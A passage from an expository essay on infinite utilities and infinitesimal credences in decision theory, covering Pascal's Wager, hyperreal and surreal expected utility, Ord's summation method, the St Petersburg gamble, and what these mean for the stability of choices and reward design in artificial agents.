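Easwaran and Monton showed that the agent would almost certainly end up wagering if it could roll at uncountably many moments, though they accept that nobody could do this. Monton's reply also seems to assume that the agent has a reason to keep tossing the coin. But if every act is worth ∞, the agent may just as well stop after the first tail.

### Giving the reward a size

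Graham Oppy suggested in 1990 that a doubter's credence in God might be infinitesimal. In *Infinity in Pascal's Wager*, he argues that anyone who accepts infinite utilities has little reason to reject infinitesimal credences. If a utility can be so large that adding to it makes no difference, a credence can be so small that taking part of it away makes no difference. He leaves the product of an infinite utility and an infinitesimal credence undefined, because no finite number is a better choice than any other. An agent with such a credence can't calculate the expected utility of wagering, so the rule to maximize expected utility doesn't require it to wager.

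Hájek considers replacing ∞ with ω, which he takes from the surreal numbers. The hyperreal ω gives the same results here. Half of ω is less than ω, and every product with an infinitesimal has a definite value:

| Credence in God | Credence × ω | Expected utility of wagering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | ω/100 | Infinite | Wager |
| 1/√ω | √ω | Infinite | Wager |
| 10/ω | 10 | About 5 | Wager |
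| 1/ω | 1 | About −4 | Don't wager |
| 1/ω² | 1/ω | About −5 | Don't wager |
| 0 | 0 | −5 | Don't wager |

With an infinitesimal credence, the reward's expected value can therefore be infinite, finite or infinitesimal. In *Do Infinitesimal Probabilities Neutralize the Infinite Utility in Pascal's Wager?*, Wenmackers (2018) concludes that an infinitesimal credence cancels the infinite reward only if it is small enough. She compares this to a version of the Wager with a finite reward, where the decision also depends on the exact credence and utility. For example, an agent should give up 5 units of utility for a reward of 1,000 if its credence in the reward is 1/100, but not if it is 1/1,000.

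The decision now depends on exactly which infinitesimal the agent assigns. Pruss showed that multiplying all of an agent's infinitesimal credences by ten would leave its choices among ordinary bets unchanged, but here it changes 1/ω to 10/ω and reverses the decision. We can't identify the agent's infinitesimal from the price it considers fair for a bet, because that price depends only on the product of the credence and the utility of the prize. On Hájek's account, an agent has credence 1/ω in a proposition if it considers 1 unit a fair price for a bet that pays ω if the proposition is true. But an agent with credence 1/(2ω) that values the same prize at 2ω would pay the same price.

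For any fixed infinitesimal credence, a large enough infinite reward still has infinite expected value. If the agent's credence is ε, a reward of 1/ε² has an expected value of 1/ε, which is infinite. An agent with credence 1/ω² would refuse a wager for a reward of ω but give up any finite amount of utility for a chance at ω⁴. To resist every such offer, its credence would have to shrink as the reward grew, or be 0.

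### Herzberg's hyperreal version

Infinite utilities also conflict with the usual justification for maximizing expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences among gambles satisfy certain axioms, it acts as though it maximizes the expected value of a real-valued utility function. One of the axioms, called the Archimedean axiom or continuity, here requires some chance of salvation to be exactly as good as $1. An agent that accepts Pascal's table prefers every positive real chance of salvation to $1, and $1 to no chance, so it violates the axiom. Edward McClennen therefore objected that Pascal can't use infinite utilities and still assume that an agent should maximize expected utility.

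Herzberg (2011), in *Hyperreal Expected Utilities and Pascal's Wager*, answers by allowing gambles with infinitesimal chances. Suppose salvation is worth ω units of utility and each dollar is worth 1. A 1/ω chance of salvation is worth $1, and a 1/(2ω) chance is worth 50 cents. Herzberg uses the transfer principle to prove a hyperreal version of the expected utility theorem. It shows that an agent can rank gambles by hyperreal expected utility if its preferences meet a weaker continuity condition, which infinitesimal chances can satisfy, along with hyperreal versions of the other axioms and a technical condition on how the preferences can be defined.

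In this version, tossing a coin is worse than wagering outright. If the agent's credence in God is p and its chance of wagering is q, the mixed strategy falls short of outright wagering by

(1 − q) × [pω − 5(1 − p)].

Herzberg proves that the shortfall is infinite whenever p is a positive real number and q is a real number below 1. For instance, it is ω/4 − 5/4 when p = q = 1/2. Having a beer may still have infinite expected utility, but wagering has more, so the agent can choose between them.

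Herzberg assumes that the agent's own credence in God is not infinitesimal. If that credence were 1/ω, the expression in square brackets would be about −4. Tossing the coin would then be better than wagering outright, and not wagering at all would be better still.

Critics also ask why salvation should be worth ω and not 2ω or ω². Herzberg replies that this choice is as harmless as the choice of a unit, since ordinary utility functions are also unique only up to scale. But changing the unit would rescale the earthly utilities as well, so it can't turn ω into ω² while a dollar stays worth 1. A better reply is that the choice makes no difference to an agent whose credences are all real. Whichever value is used, the agent first compares the chances of salvation and considers earthly goods only if these are equal. The choice does matter if the agent gives salvation credence 1/ω, because a reward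 of ω then has an expected value of 1, while a reward of ω² has an infinite one.

### A reward that nothing can exceed

Valuing salvation at ω conflicts with Pascal's theology as Hájek reads it. Pascal wrote that "Unity joined to infinity adds nothing to it", and Hájek takes him to mean that salvation is the best thing possible. But ω + 1 is greater than ω, and ω² exceeds ω by the same factor as ω exceeds 1. Hájek concludes that Pascal faces a dilemma. Either half the reward is as good as the whole, in which case tossing a coin to decide whether to wager is as good as wagering, or it isn't, and the reward seems to be a number that other rewards could exceed. Hájek saw no prospect of a value that can't be increased by addition but still shrinks when multiplied by a probability below 1.

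Herzberg constructs a system of utilities by adding to the real numbers a greatest value I and its multiples qI, for every q above 0 and up to 1. Adding a real number to I leaves it unchanged, but I/2 is less than I, so tossing a coin to decide whether to wager is worse than wagering outright. The system leaves I + I undefined, but expected utility never requires that sum because it uses only weighted averages. The main drawback is that his theorem for this system requires the agent to be indifferent among all outcomes other than salvation.

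Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, avoids giving salvation a number of its own. He measures the utility of one outcome relative to another, starting from some base outcome that is no better than either. If the agent is indifferent between a good meal and a 1/3 chance of a concert, with the base outcome otherwise, the meal's utility relative to the concert is 1/3. If it prefers every positive real chance of salvation to the meal, the meal's utility relative to salvation is 0, and salvation's utility relative to the meal is ∞. Measured relative to salvation, the agent's options are then worth:

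| Option | If God exists | If not | Expected relative utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager outright | 1 | 0 | p |
| Wager with chance q | q | 0 | pq |
| Don't wager | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Since pq is less than p whenever q is below 1, the agent should wager outright. Even if it slightly prefers salvation plus a good meal to salvation alone, the two have a relative utility of 1, because the meal is not worth any real chance of losing salvation. The earthly outcomes all get 0 in this table but keep their ordinary ratios when the agent compares them with one another.

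Bartha's theory assumes real credences. Oppy objects that this assumption is unfair to doubters, because infinitesimal credences are no more suspect than infinite utilities. But allowing infinitesimal credences doesn't always help the doubter. Herzberg notes that his second system can be extended to hyperreal probabilities. Every positive multiple of I, even an infinitesimal one, is then greater than any earthly value. Hájek gets a similar result by giving each outcome an earthly value and a heavenly value, where any difference in heavenly value takes priority. Wagering has a heavenly value of p, which is greater than 0 even if p is infinitesimal.

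An infinitesimal credence protects an agent from Pascal's Wager only if the agent would trade some infinitesimal chance of salvation for an earthly good. An agent that would trade no positive chance at all needs credence 0 to escape the argument.

Defenders of the Wager may prefer to give up Pascal's theological claim that salvation is the best thing possible. Jackson and Rogers think this claim is far less obvious than the claim that a 0.9 chance of an infinite good is better than a 0.1 chance. Wenmackers points out that a larger number on the utility scale need not correspond to any actual reward. Herzberg adds that even a saved person could be better off if the people they loved were saved too.

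### What could justify a particular infinitesimal

The usual argument for an infinitesimal credence is that there are too many possible gods. James Cargile imagined, for each real number, a god who enjoys contemplating that number above all else. Richard Gale imagined a god who rewards only believers who step on exactly one sidewalk crack in their lives, another who requires two cracks, and so on. Dividing credence equally among infinitely many gods would give each an infinitesimal credence. Gale concluded that the expected reward from any one of them is also infinitesimal.

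Oppy rejects that conclusion, because no coherent theory makes the product of an infinite number and an infinitesimal always infinitesimal. He also notes that an agent could give the one-crack god a credence of 1/2, the two-crack god 1/4 and so on, so it can consider a countable list of gods without using infinitesimals. An agent can't give each of uncountably many gods a positive real credence, which makes Cargile's example the better argument.

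Even if the agent treats all the gods alike, its credence in each may not be small enough to keep the expected reward finite. Suppose it divides a credence of 1/2 equally among N gods, where N is an infinite hypernatural number. Believing in one of them then has an expected reward of ω/(2N). This is 1/2 if N = ω, but infinite if N is about √ω and infinitesimal if N = ω². Nothing about the gods connects their number to the size of the reward. One could fix the reward independently, for example using the method of *Evaluating the Infinite* to value a unit of happiness every day forever, but the number of gods would remain arbitrary.

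An agent may also have reasons to give some gods more credence than others. William Lycan and Schlesinger argue that a perfect God deserves more credence than gods with peculiar tastes because it is the simplest hypothesis. Solomonoff's prior would give a positive real weight to any of these hypotheses that a program could specify, including each of the sidewalk-crack gods. Most of Cargile's gods would get no weight of their own, because most real numbers have no finite description. If every god with positive weight offered ω, the agent would do best to back the most probable one.

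Dividing a credence among infinitely many gods doesn't make their total credence infinitesimal, either. If gods with a combined credence of 1/10 would reward any sincere worshipper, worship has an expected reward of ω/10. However, Oppy describes a god who rewards genuine virtue but not acts that people choose by calculating their expected utility. If the agent gives this god more credence than it gives to gods who reward wagering, virtuously refusing to wager has the higher expected utility.

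An agent could also adopt an infinitesimal credence in God to avoid being moved by the wager. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* point out that a credence of ε in God and 1 − ε in God's nonexistence is coherent. But a credence of 0.3 is coherent too, and choosing ε in order to refuse the wager is as ad hoc as choosing it to refuse a mugger. Pascal seems to have anticipated the move, since he limited his conclusion to cases with a finite number of chances of loss against one of gain. Oppy concludes that in the number systems that give a value to the product of an infinitesimal credence and an infinite utility, nothing favors one choice of credence and utility over another.

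### Other credences that might block the Wager

In *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, Hájek and Jackson compare infinitesimal credences with the alternatives. Credence 0 in God's existence blocks the expected utility argument even when the reward is ∞, because 0 × ∞ counts as 0. They suspect that it is dogmatic to be certain God doesn't exist, but an agent can have credence 0 without being certain, as with the dart.

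Such an agent may still face another of Pascal's arguments, which assumes that the agent loses nothing by wagering if God doesn't exist. Wagering is then better if God exists and no worse if he doesn't, so the dominance rule favors it even at credence 0. If the agent would lose 5 units by wagering when God doesn't exist, dominance no longer applies.

Hájek and Jackson are unsure about rounding a very low credence down to 0. Attempts to say which possibilities an agent may ignore create their own problems, as they do with finite offers. Rounding also doesn't help an agent that considers God unlikely but not far-fetched.

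Hájek argues that the Wager fails if the agent's credence is imprecise and covers a range that includes 0. Susanna Rinard replies that if God's existence is contingent, such a range is irrational. The agent could let the range start at an infinitesimal, but then the size of the infinitesimal would matter again. With a range from 1/ω² to 1/10 and a reward of ω, the expected utility of wagering could be anything from about −5 to an infinite number.

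An agent that assigns no credence to God's existence, not even zero, can't calculate an expected utility for wagering. Hájek and Jackson find some support for this position in Pascal's remark that reason can decide nothing here. They add that his dominance argument is unaffected, since it uses no probabilities.

Defenders can also replace the infinite reward with a large finite one. Hájek points out that only finitely many people will ever live, so there is a smallest positive real credence that any of them will have in God. If that credence is 10⁻³⁰, a reward greater than 5 × 10³⁰ outweighs a loss of 5 units for everyone with a positive real credence. With a finite reward, wagering is also better than tossing a coin to decide whether to wager. The argument doesn't apply to people with zero or infinitesimal credences, but defenders can reasonably doubt that many people have them.

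The limits on learning support that doubt, since an experience with a positive real probability can't raise an infinitesimal credence to a real one. Witnessing a public miracle has such a probability if the agent's ordinary hypotheses allow a real chance of fraud or hallucination. If the agent would then come to think God at all likely, it already has a positive real credence in God. If salvation is worth ω, it should wager now, unless it gives at least as much credence to a god who offers the same reward for refusing.

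## Stability of choices when totals are infinite

When payoffs are infinite, as in Pascal's Wager, a choice can depend on which infinitesimal credence an agent has, even if its evidence doesn't favor one infinitesimal over another. A choice is stable if it would stay the same under any change in the agent's credences that is too small for evidence to justify. Examples of such changes are a shift from 1/ω to 10/ω and, for a program that estimates probabilities from a few thousand observations, a shift of 10⁻⁵⁰.

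With finite payoffs, stability is easy to check. Suppose every outcome has a utility between −M and M, and the agent's favorite act beats the next best by d. If the credences in each act's outcomes change by a total of at most δ, each expected utility changes by at most Mδ, so the gap between two acts changes by at most 2Mδ. The choice is therefore stable if

δ < d / (2M).

The choice survives any total change below d/(2M), which is 0.0005 when M is 1,000 and d is 1. If M is finite and d is a positive real number, no infinitesimal change can alter the choice. But if M is infinite and d is finite, d/(2M) is infinitesimal, so the choice is no longer guaranteed to survive even a change of 10⁻⁵⁰.

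### The continuity axiom

In standard expected utility theory, the continuity axiom rules out infinite utilities, and Pascal's table violates it. Under this axiom, an agent that finds C at least as good as B, and B at least as good as A, must be indifferent between B and some gamble that gives C with a real-valued probability p and A otherwise. Hájek and Jackson imagine a dial that controls p. As the agent turns the dial down from 1 to 0, there must be some point where it finds the gamble exactly as good as B.

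Suppose A is nothing, B is one good day and C is n good days, with each day equally valuable. A gamble that gives C with probability p and A otherwise is as good as B when p = 1/n. Such a point exists for every finite n, so the continuity axiom allows utilities with no upper limit. If C is an endless series of good days, no such point exists. The agent prefers the gamble at every positive real value of p, but switches to the single day at p = 0.

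Infinite expectations can arise even when every payoff is finite. *Evaluating the Infinite* describes an agent that is certain it faces a constant risk of destruction but doesn't know how large the risk is. If the rate is h per year, the agent's expected lifetime is 1/h years. If it spreads its credence evenly over all rates between 0 and 1, its overall expected lifetime is the integral of 1/h from 0 to 1, which is infinite. Designers therefore can't avoid the problem just by making the agent certain that every lifetime is finite.

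### How a chance of infinity swamps everything else

Suppose an agent values an endless good future at ω. One act gives it credence p in that future and has other effects worth a finite amount a. For a second act, these numbers are q and b. The difference in expected utility is

(p − q)ω + (a − b).

If p exceeds q by any positive real number, the first act ranks higher, whatever a and b are. Even an extra chance of 10⁻⁵⁰ outweighs any finite harm. Finite considerations affect the ranking only if p and q are equal or differ by an infinitesimal.

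Such choices are unstable whenever p and q are close. A program that calculates p and q in floating-point arithmetic might get the sixteenth decimal place wrong, and this error would outweigh every finite consideration. The agent can't safely ignore small differences between p and q either, because by its own values they matter more than anything finite.

Swamping doesn't depend on expected utility theory. Beckstead and Thomas argue that every reckless theory is "infinity-obsessed", which means it prefers any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any certain finite payoff. A reckless theory already prefers the same chance of some huge finite payoff to the certain one, and an infinite payoff is better still. They add that it is unclear how much difference this makes in ordinary situations. Setting upper and lower limits on utility would prevent swamping, but it would have the drawbacks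 they describe for finite offers.

### Adding up to ω

Ord's method in *Evaluating the Infinite* gives infinite totals different sizes. It takes the running totals of a series, which form a sequence of real numbers, and assigns the series the hyperreal that this sequence represents:

| Series | Running totals | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 + 1 + … | 1, 2, 3, … | ω |
| 2 + 2 + 2 + … | 2, 4, 6, … | 2ω |
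| 0 + 1 + 1 + … | 0, 1, 2, … | ω − 1 |
| 1 + 2 + 3 + … | 1, 3, 6, … | ω(ω + 1)/2 |

If the terms are the utilities an agent receives on successive days, improving any day raises the total, and rearranging finitely many days leaves it unchanged. But delay can lower the total. Putting an empty day before 1, 2, 3, … gives 0, 1, 2, …, which is 1 lower on every day, so the total falls by ω. Ord argues that any method that counts improvements on every day must rank the delayed stream lower.

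The method can't yet handle infinite payoffs within a stream. A stream that pays ω every day should apparently be worth ω × ω = ω², but 1 + 3 + 5 + … is also worth ω², even though it pays only a finite amount each day. Ord acknowledges that a full theory would have to resolve this.

### The St Petersburg gamble

Ord calculates expected utilities in a similar way. For a gamble with whole-number payoffs, he multiplies each payoff by its probability and adds the products in order of payoff, up to ω. The St Petersburg gamble pays 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Each of these payoffs adds 1 to the total, so the running totals for payoffs up to 1, 2, 3 and so on are

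0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, ….

The nth total is log₂ n rounded down, so the gamble is worth L, defined as log₂ ω rounded down. L is infinite but smaller than any positive real fraction of ω, such as ω/1000. A one-in-a-trillion chance of ω is therefore better than a St Petersburg ticket. A 50% chance of a ticket is worth L/2.

An agent that assigns the ticket an infinite value L should be willing to trade a guaranteed outcome worth L for it. It would then be certain to regret the trade, because every prize is finite. But any finite value would be too low, since a version of the gamble that stops after enough tosses has a higher expected value. Ord's best guess is that we should give up the principle that a gamble can't be worth more than every one of its possible outcomes.

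The method also gives odd results when the prizes change slightly. Ord notes that doubling every prize doesn't reliably double the value. The doubled prizes of 4, 8, 16 and so on each add 2 to the total, but there is one fewer of them up to ω, so the gamble is worth 2L − 2 rather than 2L.

Adding 1 to every prize can even make the gamble worse. Suppose the ultrafilter makes ω a power of 2, so that ω = 2^L. Adding 1 turns the prize of 2^L into ω + 1, which is just past the cutoff, so the total falls from L to L − 1/2^(L−1) although every prize is larger. Under other ultrafilters, the total rises by almost 1. Ord suggests adding up the prizes by probability instead, starting from the smallest prize. Doubling every prize then doubles the value, and adding 1 to every prize raises it by almost exactly 1.

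### A total whose sign is unsettled

Suppose a machine would produce a benefit of 1 on its first day, a cost of 2 on its second, a benefit of 3 on its third and so on forever. The total is

1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + …,

with running totals 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3 and so on. If the odd positions form a large set, the total is (ω + 1)/2. Otherwise it is −ω/2. An agent deciding whether to start the machine would have to know whether ω is odd or even, which depends on the ultrafilter.

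Ord calls a claim determinately true if it holds for every ultrafilter, determinately false if it holds for none, and indeterminate otherwise. The total is determinately infinite in size, with a size less than ω, and adding 7 to one day's payoff determinately raises the total by 7. It is indeterminate whether the total is positive. So an agent would have a clear reason to improve one day's payoff by 7, but no answer about whether to start the machine.

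Choosing an ultrafilter would give an answer, but delaying the machine by a day would reverse it. The running totals would become 0, 1, −1, 2, −2 and so on, making the total −(ω − 1)/2 if ω is odd and ω/2 if it is even. Whichever ultrafilter the agent uses, this total has the opposite sign to the one without the delay. The agent would therefore want to start the machine today but not tomorrow, or the reverse.

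Leaving the machine unranked avoids this reversal. Ord cites results by William Zame, Luc Lauwers and Ram Dubey showing that any ranking of utility streams that counts every improvement and ignores finite rearrangements is either incomplete or requires the axiom of choice. No explicit rule can therefore fill every such gap, so a program that uses such a ranking needs a separate rule for what to do when no option is determinately best.

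### Two agents in the Garden of Eden

In Alexander and Pedersen's garden example, an agent keeps its reward of 1 only if it never takes the forbidden action. Suppose a careful agent takes that action with probability 1% on each turn, and a careless one with probability 99%. Over infinitely many turns, both expected totals are 0 in the real numbers, but in the hyperreals they are 0.99^ω and 0.01^ω, so the careful agent ranks higher.

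Alexander and Pedersen use the garden to criticize a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007. It scores an agent by

Υ = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ),

where μ ranges over suitable computable environments, V(μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, and K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the universal machine that runs the programs.

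Alexander and Pedersen choose the machine so that the garden alone determines both scores:

1. They pair every environment with a mirror image in which each reward has the opposite sign. Both agents ignore their rewards, so their expected totals in the two environments are opposite.
2. On a symmetric machine, the programs for an environment and its mirror image have the same length. The two contributions cancel, and both agents score 0.
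3. They alter the machine so that the garden takes 1 bit and its mirror image takes 2. All other pairs still cancel, which leaves a score of V/2 − V/4 = V/4, where V is the expected total in the garden.

With real numbers, both agents still score 0. The hyperreal version of the measure takes the weighted sum after each turn and uses the hyperreal number that this sequence of sums represents, which gives scores of 0.99^ω/4 and 0.01^ω/4. Alexander and Pedersen prove that the two versions differ by at most an infinitesimal if expected totals stay between −1 and 1 after every turn.

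The example shows that the real-valued measure can miss a difference, but it uses a machine designed for that purpose. Alexander and Pedersen conjecture that the same thing happens with more familiar machines. They can't easily give an example because the sums are intractable.

Comparing the agents turn by turn gives the same ranking without infinitesimals, and the proof that the careful agent has the higher hyperreal score relies on this comparison. Discounting also ranks the careful agent higher. If each turn's reward counts for 99% as much as the previous turn's, the careful agent's expected total is about 0.50 and the careless one's about 0.01. A 1% chance on each turn that the garden closes would give the same numbers. Alexander and Pedersen accept that discounting would work, but note that Legg and Hutter had reasons not to use it.

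The discounted ranking is also more stable. The hyperreal scores differ by only an infinitesimal, so the ranking would reverse if one more environment on the list gave the careless agent an advantage of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Reversing the discounted ranking would take an advantage comparable to 0.49.

### Whether real-valued rewards can serve a general agent

Alexander (2020) argues in *The Archimedean trap* that reinforcement learning with real-valued rewards will probably not lead to artificial general intelligence. A general agent should be able to attempt any task a person can, including tasks whose rewards real numbers can't accurately represent.

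One example is composing music. Suppose there is an endless sequence of songs, each significantly more beautiful than the last, and a masterpiece significantly more beautiful than all of them. Suppose also that a significantly better song must earn at least r more reward, for some fixed positive real number r. The songs' rewards then eventually pass every real number, so no real number is large enough to be the masterpiece's reward. For readers who doubt that beauty works this way, Alexander gives a similar sequence of mathematical theories, in which each theory proves that the previous one is consistent, and a further theory proves that all of them together are consistent.

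The argument depends on the fixed gap r. If the rewards only have to put the songs in the right order, the songs can get 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, and the masterpiece can get 2. Real numbers can order any countable set of outcomes, including everything a program could write as a finite string. But later improvements then add almost no reward, so an agent has little reason to work for them.

Alexander's example of delayed rewards is harder to answer. A red button gives a reward of 1 on every press. A blue button gives ω on its 1st, 2nd, 4th, 8th press and so on, and nothing on other presses. If a designer replaces ω with a million, the agent eventually prefers the red button. After press 1,048,576 of the blue button, the agent would need another 1,048,576 presses to get the next million, and the same number of red presses would give more. Alexander objects that raising the blue rewards as the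 waits grow longer would amount to programming in the right answer.

But if the agent will make at most T presses, a fixed blue reward of T + 1 is enough, because the red rewards can't total more than T. For an agent with no time limit, the designer could use an ordered pair of real numbers, comparing blue rewards first and red ones only to break ties. In either case, the agent keeps pressing blue as long as another blue reward is within reach.

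Infinite rewards can also make an agent behave badly. Alexander cites a survey of reinforcement learning, according to which a medical agent should avoid a patient's death no matter what, but the usual algorithms fail when a reward is infinitely negative. An agent that could handle such a reward would choose treatments by the risk of death alone. It would refuse to relieve severe pain if doing so raised that risk by 10⁻⁵⁰. Patients accept much larger risks for much smaller benefits, so a large finite penalty seems closer to what they want.

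The step from rewards to ability is also doubtful, because an agent trained with real-valued rewards might still understand the tasks about songs and theories and attempt them when asked. Alexander himself suggests avoiding exotic numbers by training agents on comparisons between outcomes instead of numerical rewards. Among number systems with infinite rewards, he finds sums of powers of one infinitesimal practical but too limited, and the hyperreals impractical because nobody can specify an ultrafilter. He considers the surreal numbers the most promising, though hardly practical.

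### Surreal decision theory

In *Surreal Decisions*, Chen and Rubio (2020) develop a decision theory in which utilities and credences can both be surreal numbers. They begin with three gambles on a fair coin, which all pay an infinite amount on heads but pay 10,000, nothing and −10,000 respectively on tails. The first is clearly better than the second, and the second than the third, but all three have the same expected utility if the infinite amount is ∞. If it is the surreal number ω, their expected utilities are ω/2 + 5,000, ω/2 and ω/2 − 5,000. The theory can also subtract infinite losses from infinite gains. A gamble with a 90% chance of gaining ω and a 10% chance of losing ω is worth 0.8ω, whereas the same gamble with ∞ in place of ω gives ∞ − ∞, which is undefined.

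Chen and Rubio prove that an agent's preferences fit the theory if and only if they satisfy versions of the standard axioms. Like Herzberg's version, their continuity axiom allows infinitesimal chances, which are greater than 0 but smaller than every positive real number. The theory covers only finitely many states, so it doesn't yet apply to the St Petersburg gamble.

The new settings remove the jump at 0 but create many places where a choice can flip. In one of Chen and Rubio's examples, an agent has credence 0.5 in Zeus, who gives his followers an infinite reward Z and takes Z from everyone else. It has credence 0.1 in Apollo, who gives atheists a reward A that is larger than every finite power of Z. The agent should be an atheist, because 0.1 × A is greater than Z. If its credence in Apollo is instead 1/A, his reward is worth 1 in expectation, and the agent should follow Zeus. If its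 credence in Apollo is 1/√A, which is also infinitesimal, his reward is worth √A in expectation, which is greater than Z, so the agent should be an atheist again.

Chen and Rubio conclude that the right choice depends on the agent's credences, which should respond to evidence. Ordinary evidence can change a real-valued credence but can't make it infinitesimal. They imagine a man named Blaise who won't sell a ticket to salvation at any price, then hears so much evidence that the ticket is fake that he becomes willing to sell. They infer that his credence that it is genuine has become infinitesimal. But if the evidence had at least a positive real probability r of appearing given a genuine ticket, then by conditionalization his new credence is at least r times his old one, so it is still a positive real number. He could reach an infinitesimal credence only through evidence that would be infinitely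 unlikely if the ticket were genuine.

### Rescaling an infinitesimal when payoffs are infinite

Pruss's rescaling leaves an agent's choices among finite bets unchanged, but it can reverse a choice with infinite payoffs, as it did in the Wager. Suppose an agent can give up 5 units of utility for a backup that might preserve a stream of 1 unit a day forever, which Ord's method values at ω. The agent refuses the backup if its credence that the backup will save the stream is 1/ω, but accepts if that credence is 10/ω, because the backup's expected value is then 10 units.

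Chen and Rubio acknowledge a related limit. In their example, an agent has credence 0.6 in one god and 0.4 in another, and each god offers ω. No finite bribe could make the agent switch to the second god, because switching would lose it 0.2ω. But if the first god's lead were only 10/ω, a bribe of 11 units would be enough. After rescaling by ten, the lead would be 100/ω and the same bribe would fail.

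The unit of time can have the same effect. Ord's sum covers ω periods. If the periods are hours instead of days, a stream of 1 unit a day is worth ω/24. At a credence of 10/ω, the backup is worth about 0.42 instead of 10, and the agent no longer pays for it. Ord suggests that it may not matter which infinite number we use as a unit, much as we could have chosen a different rod as the meter. That seems right for an agent comparing constant streams with real credences, since changing the unit multiplies all the streams by the same factor, but the unit does matter when an agent weighs such a stream, at an infinitesimal credence, against a finite cost.

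The unit cancels if the credence and the payoff come from the same process. Suppose a machine has a 1/2 chance of failing in its first year, 1/3 in its second, 1/4 in its third and so on. It survives n years with probability

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1).

Suppose also that the machine's owner gets 1 unit for every year, but only if the machine never fails. The expected payoff is ω/(ω + 1), which is infinitesimally less than 1. Measuring time in hours divides the number of years by 8,760 in both the payoff and the probability, so the result is still infinitesimally less than 1. The choice is stable, but this stability doesn't require infinitesimals. If the owner instead collects n units if the machine survives n years, the expected payoff is n/(n + 1), which has an ordinary limit of 1 as n grows.
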